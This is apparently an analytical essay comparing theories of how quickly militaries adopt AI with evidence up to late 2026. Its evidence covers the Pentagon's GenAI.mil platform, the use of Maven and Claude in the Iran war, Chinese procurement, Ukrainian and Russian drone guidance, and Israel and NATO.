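Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known argument that AI will follow the usual pattern. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, predicts that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They argue that developing AI methods, building applications and adopting them each move at their own speed. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with law firms. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses the model is an innovation, and diffusion means getting firms to use the tool widely.

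Narayanan lists different obstacles for each stage. A product may be able to do a task but not be reliable enough to sell. Users need time to learn it, and organisations, laws and social norms all have to adjust. These obstacles can slow adoption even if AI research doesn't slow down. The models have improved enormously since 2025, which shows how fast invention is but little about the later stages.

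Narayanan and Kapoor made an exception for military AI, writing that it has "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". Scott Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, offers such an analysis in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026), an essay for Lawfare. He argues that armed forces adopt AI faster than businesses because the usual restraints are weak.

Hospitals illustrate those restraints. Developers have produced plenty of medical AI, but doctors prefer methods they trust, and courts can hold them liable if an unfamiliar tool harms a patient. Armed forces, by contrast, have rivals, so they fear adopting AI too late more than they fear making mistakes with it. The Pentagon's AI strategy states that "speed wins" and threatens the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. Taxpayers pay for failed projects, and soldiers and civilians on the battlefield may be harmed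 if a weapon or targeting system fails. Military secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes, whereas a judge soon notices when a lawyer cites a case that a chatbot invented.

Sullivan writes that Israel used AI tools to increase the number of targets it identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. In another of Sullivan's examples, the US military reportedly used Claude to help begin its operations in Iran less than 24 hours after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a security risk, which suggests that the model was already hard to do without.

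These examples show that militaries deploy AI quickly. Full adoption also requires learning what works, and Sullivan's reasons for speed could slow that learning. The Army kept flying the Shadow drone beside its helicopters for a decade, although the pairing disappointed, because it didn't risk bankruptcy. A company would probably have dropped the pairing sooner. Secrecy also slows learning, since a unit can't learn from a failure that another unit has classified. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, adds that scarcity pushes America's adversaries towards choices that increase lethality more than the choices encouraged by abundant Western budgets.

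The two positions are therefore largely compatible. Armed forces may start using AI sooner than hospitals and still take as long to reorganise around it.

The delay will also vary between military tasks. In their 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for an organisation to slowly adopt it. They had criminals and terrorists in mind, but a small military hacking unit is in a similar position. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre expects militaries to adopt AI fastest in cyberwarfare because it takes place entirely on computers, while physical war depends on logistics.

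### Features that could shorten the lag

New technologies of all kinds may be spreading faster than they used to. An IMF article (2025) describes the productivity gains from information technology as unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early impact of steam, and concludes that society has become better at using new technologies. AI also has several features that electricity lacked.

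The most obvious reason AI might spread faster is that it is software. Electrification needed power stations, wiring and new machinery, whereas a military with secure networks and spare computing capacity can give everyone on those networks a new model at once, and update it later without replacing their laptops. The Pentagon has already offered frontier models to millions of personnel through GenAI.mil.

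People can also use frontier AI in plain language. IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications* says ChatGPT appeals to people because anyone can type a question and get a coherent answer. A soldier can start without a technical course or even permission. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* lists bottom-up "shadow" use, which spreads outside official programmes, as one of the four main ways armed forces are adopting AI. Shadow use is fast, but it leaves leaders unsure what their units depend on.

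Some AI reduces the training that other equipment requires. Joshi told ChinaTalk that an average Ukrainian drone pilot hits the target perhaps 15–20% of the time, partly because jamming cuts the signal near the end. With software that steers the drone over the last stretch, a pilot with about half an hour's training hits it more than 80% of the time. Those figures come from conversations with operators and companies, so they may be generous. Even so, the software reduces the need for skilled people, which most historical innovations increased.

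The strongest reason to expect AI to spread faster than earlier general-purpose technologies is that it can help with its own integration. A frontier model can write the code that connects it to an old logistics database, sort badly labelled records, and draft the training manual. Much of the complementary work that held back earlier technologies was skilled labour of this kind, such as redesigning factories around the dynamo, which the technologies could not do themselves. How much time this saves will depend partly on whether security officials give the model access to the systems it is supposed to connect.

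Adding Claude to Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, recently produced quick results, partly because the Pentagon had been developing Maven since 2017 and already had the data feeds, software and trained users in place. According to Steckler, an intelligence official said that Maven's image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. A better model will probably help less where a military has not done that groundwork. Steckler also points out that faster targeting brought neither strategic success in Iran nor a new way of fighting.

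### Data, doctrine and hardware

Data are a bottleneck because a general model contains little information about a particular force's equipment, units and enemies. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project said the service's data were in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. Models can help tidy such data, but they cannot recover data that nobody kept. A Navy technology official said the service was capturing only a tiny percentage of what its warships' sensors produce. Enemies will also try to corrupt the data that remain, and China is reportedly training soldiers to do this.

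Doctrine takes time because large numbers of people have to agree on it, practise it and trust it. An AI could draft a new manual overnight, but officers would still need exercises to decide whether they trusted it. Steckler gives the example of the US Army's physical fitness test, which the Army began to replace in 2013 and did not settle until June 2025. Delays persist even in war. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and experienced pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024 and took several more months to have much effect.

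Hardware limits AI even when the product is only software. The Pentagon has requested $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure, but Congress had not approved the money as of August 2026, and data centres take years to build. The limits are tighter on a drone, which has to carry its own chip and battery. Steckler reports that the best object-recognition models that can run on such devices perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. That gap will probably narrow as chips improve. Steckler expects a major war to remove political and bureaucratic obstacles first, while shortages of batteries, rare earths and older types of chip would persist.

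### Whether far more capable AI would break the pattern

All of this assumes that AI remains a tool that people slowly learn to use. Some writers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, to make that assumption false. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* considers an extreme case, in which explosive advances leave one side with weapons and tactics so superior that it could dominate the other. OpenAI researchers give a more modest example. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have advanced as far as it otherwise would in a century, and submarines that navies are planning today might no longer be able to hide.

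Horowitz told ChinaTalk that this kind of argument rests on two questionable assumptions. The first is that AGI will arrive at a single moment when capabilities jump, whereas AI may keep improving without one. The second is that a technical breakthrough is the same as adoption by a government, which the history of military innovation suggests is wrong. He accepts that an AI equivalent to 10,000 tireless Einsteins would produce breakthroughs, perhaps in stealth materials, batteries or submarine detection. But he argues that nobody can say in advance which would come when, and that armed forces would still have to turn them into equipment and learn to fight with it. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* makes the related argument that AGI would be information technology and could have a military effect only through hardware or infrastructure.

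Horowitz's reply is a good argument against the idea of an overnight transformation, but it is less convincing if AI does much of the work of adoption itself, such as writing software, planning exercises and finding flaws in the doctrine for its use. His evidence comes from aircraft carriers and missiles, which could not do this work.

How much such help would matter depends on how much of the delay it could reach. If AI can speed up a share *s* of the work by a factor of *k*, and the steps follow one another, then

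new lag = old lag × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

If an adoption would normally take ten years and AI does half of the work ten times faster, the lag falls to five and a half years. Even an infinitely fast AI could not get it below five. If AI can do 90% of the work, the same tenfold speed-up cuts the lag to less than two years. So the disagreement is more about how much of adoption consists of work AI can do, as opposed to building things, waiting for approval and winning people's trust, than about how intelligent AI will become. That share is probably high for a hacking unit and low for a fleet of submarines. Nobody has a reliable estimate for most other military tasks.

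## How the US military has taken up frontier AI

In about three years, the US military went from restricting chatbots to urging all its personnel to use them. This shift is the best public evidence so far on whether the older theories of military innovation apply to frontier AI, although most of the figures come from officials and companies with a stake in the effort.

### From restrictions to GenAI.mil

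The Pentagon was wary at first. In August 2023 it set up Task Force Lima to work out where generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images) might be useful and what could go wrong. The next month the Space Force, worried about data security, told its personnel to stop using web-based tools such as ChatGPT on government computers until it had approved them. In 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory opened an experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, on the Pentagon's unclassified network.

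Few people used these early tools. James Mazol, a senior research official at the Pentagon, estimates that about 80,000 of its three million personnel were using generative AI when President Trump's second term began in January 2025, as Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. That is under 3%. A likely reason is that most personnel had no permission to use a good model on the networks where they worked. Cost does not explain the low figure, since commercial chatbots were already cheap.

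GenAI.mil removed that obstacle for unclassified work. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 as a single website where service members, civilian employees and contractors could use commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini. It launched 54 days after the order to build it, according to *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), a CNAS essay by Joshua Marcuse of Google's public-sector business. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force soon made it their preferred AI system for office work.

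### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memorandum that put speed first. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release.

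Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. His list of likely "blockers" included testing, contracting, hiring and the security accreditation that software needs to get an "authority to operate" on a government network. Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. An official account carried by Air University quotes Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

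Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that the Pentagon should have removed many of the rules it has cleared away long before it did. But they argue that the Pentagon also needs engineers, usable data and secure computers, which a board cannot produce by granting waivers. This is close to Ding and Dafoe's point that the need for complementary changes holds back a general-purpose technology.

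Most scholars of military innovation would accept the strategy's definition of an "AI-first" force. Hegseth wrote that adding AI to existing ways of working was not enough, and that units should redesign their work as if AI had existed when they first organised it. He ordered each service chief and combatant commander to appoint someone to develop AI tools and ways of fighting in tandem.

Future funding for each AI system is to depend mainly on how much people use it and on its "mission impact". Use is far easier to count than impact, so offices have a good reason to get people to log in whether or not the tool helps them. The Army's Shadow drone received favourable reports for years under similar incentives.

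The 30-day rule has had mixed results. Marcuse writes that Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the military and the public on the same day, May 19, 2026. ChatGPT took much longer to reach the platform. In June, OpenAI expected it to arrive in "early July", according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). It arrived on August 31, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. Grok joined the same day, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The dispute with Anthropic had kept Claude off the platform.

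For almost nine months, a platform meant to offer a choice of models had only Google's. The two cases suggest that a company can update its models quickly once the Pentagon has accredited its service, but a new supplier may wait months to join the platform. If so, the 30-day rule favours companies already on the platform, which works against the competition Hegseth also wants.

### Memorandum 11 and the intelligence agencies

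The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, is a directive on AI that covers both the military and the intelligence agencies. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject and has four headings: adoption, adaptation of commercial products, assurance that AI is reliable and controllable, and accountability for its lawful use.

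Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The memorandum's section on adoption supports this reading, since it calls for making frontier models widely available "without delay". But Trump also ordered officials to write standard methods for testing AI and to plan a test range for national security uses. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum neither names an office responsible for assurance nor funds the work. They also write that it requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but that deadline is not in the published text. It comes from Hegseth's January strategy and applies only to the Pentagon.

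The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. That period ended on September 3, apparently without a public announcement of a new version. The military and intelligence agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to change their purchasing so they could quickly bring in advanced models from several companies. They had the same deadline to begin sharing data and models and to create a training curriculum.

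Much less is publicly known about the intelligence agencies' use of frontier AI than about the military's. Some agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Mazol says the Pentagon will extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks. The theory of sustaining uses implies that intelligence analysts should adopt language models readily, because they spend much of their time reading and comparing reports. But there are no public user counts comparable to those for GenAI.mil, so outsiders cannot yet check whether they have.

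### How many people use GenAI.mil

The number of GenAI.mil users grew quickly. It was more than 1.2 million by April 2026, according to an official cited in Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*. It reached 1.5 million in June (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*) and almost 1.7 million at the beginning of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

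The figures for September conflict. Mazol said on September 22 that 1.7 million people had used the platform. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the higher figure to the Pentagon's top AI officer. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the total number who have ever used the platform. Mazol may have repeated the July total, or the two officials may have counted different things, such as people and log-ins. A total of about two million would fit the growth earlier in the year, but it would be surprising if nearly all of those people had used the platform in the same week.

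The share of personnel is also uncertain. Mazol's 1.7 million is 57% of three million people, but Marcuse calls the same number 42% of the "total defense population", which implies about four million people. Either share is high for a platform in its first year. Electric motors took much longer to spread through American factories, but adopting them required owners to buy the motors and move their machines, which is much harder than opening a web page, as a soldier does to use the platform.

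Marcuse argues that the Pentagon has overtaken most large private companies in the speed and scale of its AI adoption. He has a commercial interest in this claim and gives no company figures for comparison. But the claim fits Sullivan's view that armed forces take up AI faster than businesses, at least if adoption means giving people access.

### What they use it for

Far fewer people use GenAI.mil heavily. According to Mazol, about half a million are "power users", who seem to use generative AI almost every day for their jobs. That is roughly one in six personnel, or three in ten of the 1.7 million who have tried the platform. It is still about six times as many people as were using generative AI at all in early 2025.

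Marcuse reports that users had processed more than 11 million documents by August. That averages six or seven documents per user since the launch. The average leaves out conversations that involve no document, and it combines people who use the platform every day with people who tried it once. Even so, it suggests that many of the 1.7 million users have barely changed how they work.

Most of the known uses are office work. OpenAI's product is meant for planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with the company's work told Vincent that staff could use it to set up repeatable tasks such as filling in travel forms. Officials have also used GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress, according to Hale.

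Personnel have also built agents with a tool that Google made available in March. Within five weeks they had created more than 100,000, for tasks ranging from analysing images to drafting reports. This total counts every agent equally, however much it is used, and nobody has published how many are still in use.

Sustaining uses of AI are also spreading outside the platform's chat window. In September the Pentagon introduced procedures for AI-assisted software development (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). In October it announced a trial of AI for managing the classification of sensitive documents (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). A task force that buys defences against drones has begun using AI agents to inform its purchasing plans (Vincent, 2026, *How AI agents are informing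 JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak*).

A shortage of computing power could limit heavier use. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He wants people to use models no larger than their tasks require. Mazol added that the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. Access is cheap per user, but if the other 2.5 million personnel used AI as much as the current half million users do, the Pentagon might not have enough secure computers to run it.

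### The pace-setting projects

The strategy's seven "pace-setting" projects were supposed to show that the Pentagon could do more than hand out accounts. Hegseth gave each project a single leader, required monthly progress reports and set a six-month deadline of July 9 for a first demonstration by users. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status.

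That does not accurately describe all seven. GenAI.mil was already in wide use, and the Pentagon had announced the launch of Agent Network in June. The table combines the purposes in Hegseth's strategy with the progress described in the Potomac Officers Club's August overview.

| Project | Purpose | Publicly reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find new ways to fight with and against AI | Four small drones attacked inflatable tanks in Florida in January; a second trial was due in June |
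| Agent Network | Use agents in planning and managing battles | Launched in June with the US commands for Europe, the Pacific, and Central and South America |
| Ender's Foundry | Simulate combat with AI-equipped enemies | None |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years | None |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more responsive | None |
| GenAI.mil | Give all personnel access to leading models | In wide use |
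| Enterprise Agents | Develop a standard way to build agents for office work | No separate demonstration |

ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon chose 25 companies for the second Swarm Forge trial. The Pentagon has apparently not announced the trial's results, or a first demonstration of Ender's Foundry, Open Arsenal or Project Grant. Some of these events may have taken place in secret, because the projects involve sensitive intelligence and war plans, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has since caught up.

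Agent Network is the most interesting case because its agents could eventually change what military staffs do. They monitor data and intelligence and are meant to offer commanders options within seconds, though the Pentagon says they do not make targeting or strike decisions. The software has launched with three commands, but no public results show that it helps them plan better.

Missing a six-month deadline is weak evidence of resistance, since ambitious projects are often late. Stronger evidence is that GenAI.mil, which requires the least change in how units fight, has produced by far the most results.

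### Claude and Maven in the Iran war

Frontier AI had its first large test in combat on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes Claude as an additional reasoning layer. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

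The United States struck more than 1,000 targets that day and 13,000 in the first 38 days. Kane and Chaudhry write that the early tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The available weapons and much else had also changed since then, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from AI.

The targeting rates that Steckler reports from an intelligence official need careful reading for the same reason. The rise from 1,000 targets a day with image recognition to 5,000 with Claude concerns processing targets, not attacking them. The strikes averaged about 340 a day over the 38 days:

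13,000 strikes ÷ 38 days ≈ 342 strikes a day.

If the official's figures are right, image recognition alone could have processed enough targets for an average day. Claude may still have saved a lot of labour, helped staff choose between targets or made the intense first day possible. It probably did much less to increase the total number of strikes, which also depended on aircraft, munitions and commanders' approval. The official did not define a "processed" target, and nobody outside the programme knows how many targets Maven identified correctly, so it is hard to be more precise.

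AI also helped to protect aircrews, a benefit that does not depend on how well the war is going. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20–30 minutes to two or three seconds.

Steckler sees neither strategic success nor a change in how America fights, and compares the campaign with Vietnam, where the number of sorties and bombs was a notoriously poor measure of success.

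Events since then mostly support the first half of his judgement. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told his superiors that the target list was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

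Cooper gives a more favourable account, saying that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. Iran may well be weaker than it was in February, but attacks were still continuing nine months later, which is hard to reconcile with a decisive result.

The outcome of the war is a poor test of Maven. The software can help a commander find and rank targets, but it cannot determine which losses, if any, would make Iran's leaders give in. A quick victory would not have proved the value of AI either, because the United States was already far stronger than Iran.

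Steckler's claim about how America fights is easier to assess. In a familiar kind of campaign, aircraft and missiles struck a long list of fixed and moving targets. This was not an innovation under Rosen's definition, because no combat arm fought in a new way. It might be one under Horowitz's definition, since Maven may have changed the daily work of ordinary targeting staff. Stanley says operators have rebuilt their process around the algorithms, but he has given few details.

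Maven has become more firmly established since the war began. It had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a formal programme of record by the end of the fiscal year on September 30, which would give it a regular place in the budget. Wartime improvisations often end with the war, so a permanent budget is better evidence of adoption than the growth in users.

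Stanley also said the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but still weak at connecting its supply chains and logistics, which it would need to do in a war lasting many months. Targeting staff had one system and years of prepared data to build on, but supply records are spread across many offices and private companies. Improving them takes the kind of broad, slow change that Ding and Dafoe expect.

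### Drones and the predictions so far

Disruptive uses of AI have made some progress, mostly in purchasing and planning. The Pentagon was still organising the Autonomous Warfare Command in December, but it plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a recent competition, according to Harper's (2026) *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*.

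An order that large is hard to call a stall, but it is not yet adoption. Steckler notes that even the better drones still need a lot of help from a pilot. A cheap drone flown by an infantry soldier also threatens fewer careers than one that could replace a fighter or a helicopter. If fully autonomous drones are still rare in a few years, immature technology will be as plausible an explanation as resistance from officers.

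The table sets the main predictions against the American evidence up to early December 2026.

| Prediction | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost speeds uptake (Horowitz) | Users rose from about 80,000 in early 2025 to about 1.7 million by July 2026. Cheap chatbots existed earlier, but uptake was slow until leaders provided access. | Supported, although low cost was not enough by itself |
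| Sustaining uses come first (Horowitz) | Personnel mainly use frontier models for office work and to speed up existing targeting. | Supported, although these uses are also technically easier |
| Disruptive uses stall (Horowitz and most accounts of service resistance) | The new command is unfinished and results from the second swarm trial are not public, but the Pentagon is ordering drones in large numbers. | Too early to tell |
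| Full effects take decades (Ding and Dafoe) | Access and targeting changed within months, while logistics and ways of fighting have changed much less. Rapid early uses are compatible with slow full adoption. | Too early to tell |

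## How China, Russia, Ukraine and other states compare

It is hard to tell what drives AI adoption in the United States military, because the country has plenty of money, the strongest AI companies and, since February 2026, a war with Iran. Other countries combine these conditions differently. Ukraine is much poorer and is fighting for its survival, Russia is fighting under sanctions, and China is rich and at peace. China should be well ahead of Ukraine in adoption if money matters most, but behind if wartime pressure does.

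Most of the evidence from Ukraine and Russia concerns small image-recognition models on drones, not frontier AI. It is therefore a better guide to how militaries change under pressure than to how quickly they adopt language models.

### What China has asked for and what it has fielded

Chinese leaders want the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to move from relying on networks and data to "intelligentization", their term for using AI and similar technologies. PLA doctrine is to paralyse an enemy by striking the sensors, communications and command posts that link its forces, and AI is supposed to help find the weak points.

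Purchasing documents are the best public evidence of how the PLA is pursuing military AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests were for tools that included ones to predict social unrest from news and social media, detect American ships and submarines, make deepfakes, and control more than 80 aircraft at once. Some were for language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so parts of the PLA wanted such models within about two years of ChatGPT's release.

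But these requests are only plans. Most were for small sums, many set deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues think many were trial purchases, and they could not tell whether the products worked or whether any unit kept them. China publishes no user count to compare with GenAI.mil's.

Exercises are slightly better evidence. Ruzic cites one in March 2026 in which uncrewed boats patrolled and intercepted vessels together off the city of Zhuhai. That suggests the boats can work as a group in a planned demonstration, but not that ordinary crews use them.

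Chinese officers have said little in public about language models. The clearest complaint in the sources comes from the PLA, which, according to Probasco and colleagues, distrusts its officers' decision-making and hopes that AI advice will compensate. This gives the PLA a strong reason to buy such systems, but it may make them harder to use well, since an officer who struggles to judge a plan will also struggle to judge a machine's plan. Chinese scholars also often write that military networks are hard to secure, and most AI advice would have to travel over them.

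### Whether central direction speeds China up

Ruzic argues that it does. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese state steers civilian technology into military use through permanent channels. It also sets technical standards for AI directly, while Western standards are negotiated among many parties, and it funds AI whether or not there is a war. A Chinese company would presumably find it much harder than Anthropic did to refuse the military's terms.

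Ruzic also cites articles in the PLA's newspaper by Wang Ronghui, who proposes "dissipative warfare". This means keeping an enemy's systems in disorder by acting faster than its people can review and approve decisions. A military that plans to fight this way is unlikely to require many such reviews of its own decisions.

The contract records make central direction look less effective. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties still led. Of the 1,560 organisations that won a contract, only 338 won more than one. Many PLA requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out new companies. The PLA makes exceptions, since DeepSeek was founded only in 2023.

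Thousands of small purchases also look more like scattered experiments than parts of a single plan. If the PLA turns out to have learned quickly, delegation may have helped as much as central direction.

Central direction probably helps most with access, because leaders can order every unit to install a system. It helps less with learning, which depends on junior officers reporting that a system doesn't work. The US Army was slow to act on such reports about the Shadow drone, and a military that distrusts its officers could easily do worse. No one can test any of this yet. Ruzic acknowledges that the account of China is inferred from outward signs, because its institutions are closed to foreign observers.

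### How Ukraine made its drones more accurate

Most of Ukraine's attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report based on dozens of interviews, found that small, cheap FPV drones usually succeeded in only 10–15% of missions, and that even very skilled pilots succeeded in only 30–50%. Russian jammers often cut the radio link within 200–300 metres of a valuable target. Hills also block the signal, and the video can arrive two or three seconds late, which makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit.

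A guidance module, a small computer on the drone, takes over for that last stretch. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and selects the target on the screen. The module then locks on to the target's image and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails. One such module, ZIR, is about the size of a bar of soap and can lock on from a kilometre away, well outside the range of a local jammer.

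CSIS estimates that AI navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate is plausible but rough, since some of the people CSIS interviewed make these systems. CSIS also counts a drone as reaching its target if it lands within a "reasonable radius", so the drone may hit a tank but miss its weakest point. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports a similar rise, from 20% to 80%, in preliminary data from one brigade. Joshi gave ChinaTalk similar figures, but all three sets could come partly from the same companies and units.

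Sources disagree about the price. Steckler gives $300 per drone for modules from a Ukrainian company called The Fourth Law, while DroneXL gives about $70 and RBC-Ukraine gives $50–100 for its basic model. The difference hardly affects whether a module is worth buying:

cost per drone that arrives = (price of drone + price of module) ÷ share that arrive.

Suppose a drone costs $700 and 15% of drones reach their targets. The cost per drone that gets through is then about $4,700. If adding a $300 module to each drone raised the share that reach their targets to 75%, the cost would fall to about $1,300. The module would pay for itself even if it raised the share to only 22%.

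The module costs little and leaves the pilot's job intact, so Horowitz's theory predicts it would spread quickly, and it did. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. DroneXL (2026) reports that guidance for the last stretch of flight was standard across the FPV fleet by October 2025. Steckler, writing in August 2026, says only that "many" FPV drones have some AI.

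### Battlefield feedback and resistance from above

Ukraine's engineers learn quickly whether their products work. According to Ruzic, charities pay for equipment within days, and a government programme called Brave1 moves civilian technology into combat within weeks. Software developers work close to the front and update their products while the fighting continues.

The American drone maker Skydio shows how useful this feedback is. It told CSIS that it had designed its X2 drone to meet US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. Although Skydio had skilled engineers, the X2 could not change radio frequencies to avoid interference, and it performed badly in Ukraine. Skydio's staff then visited the country more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to build a new model that resists jamming.

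The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that even during the war, Ukraine's highest levels of command at first resisted FPV drones, and later drones controlled through a long fibre-optic cable, because both seemed low-tech. Russia gained an early advantage before demand from front-line units overcame these doubts. The commanders weren't resisting AI as such. Fibre-optic control is an alternative to AI guidance, since jammers can't affect either, so wartime pressure to adopt whatever works sometimes favours a simpler technology over AI.

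Some of the changes now look permanent. Ukraine has a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, and buys guidance modules as a distinct category of equipment. The changes have also been expensive. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Ukraine set aside about €30 billion for nine million drones in 2026, an average of roughly €3,300 each.

### Most drones still need a pilot

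Uncrewed machines now do much of the fighting in Ukraine. Drones account for over 95% of strikes, according to Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov (cited in Thomas, 2026). Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, including supply runs and evacuations, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026).

These figures count uncrewed machines, most of which people control remotely. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of robots and drones and no infantry, but human operators steered the machines. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI has mainly sped up analysis, navigation and target identification, while people still control decisions to kill. The paper describes small teams of people and machines as more practical than autonomous swarms.

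Full autonomy, which DroneXL judged in 2025 to be years away, may come sooner than that. Kryzhanivska reports that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2, 2026, with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, choose and attack targets without an operator. These designs run on a computer that costs about $100. It is unclear whether the drones that hit Kyiv chose their own targets. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

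### Russia's adaptation under sanctions

Russia's best-known example is the Lancet, a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. It costs $30,000–35,000 and often destroys equipment worth millions. Ruzic writes that its maker, ZALA, hears directly from operators and responds within weeks to the problems they report. Russia claims that 77.7% of Lancets hit their targets, but it has a reason to exaggerate.

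Sanctions have made parts harder for Russia to get but have not cut off the supply. Lancet drones have used smuggled Nvidia computers, and Ukrainian intelligence found 93 foreign-made electronic components in a newer Russian drone, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*.

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has kept a technical lead for long. Both have been working on drones that recognise their targets since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War. CSIS notes that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, although encryption makes its software slower to copy. Defences also adapt. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, told reporters in December that Ukraine now shoots down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones (Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*),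 though he still called the remaining 20% a "bloody awful situation".

### Israel and the NATO allies

Israel is the closest example here of a small state with high organisational capital. Its early use of precision weapons in battle is evidence of this, separate from its record with AI. Israel has since adopted AI targeting systems, including Gospel and Lavender, and greatly increased the number of targets it identifies. The consequences have become a warning to other militaries. But Israel also faces constant threats, so its speed could come from those threats or from its organisational capital.

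NATO has to coordinate 32 countries that want different things. It can set technical standards and give advice, but the members decide what to buy. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (Herzog and Kunertova, 2024) reports that NATO's programme for start-ups, DIANA, had a budget of €50 million, compared with over $4 billion for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A separate investment fund, backed by 23 countries, has €1 billion to spend over 15 years, or about €67 million a year.

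NATO was also short of expertise. Putting its technology strategy into practice involved about a quarter of its staff and took specialists away from other work. Herzog and Kunertova also worry that if the United States adopts new technology much faster than its allies, American and allied forces will find it harder to fight together.

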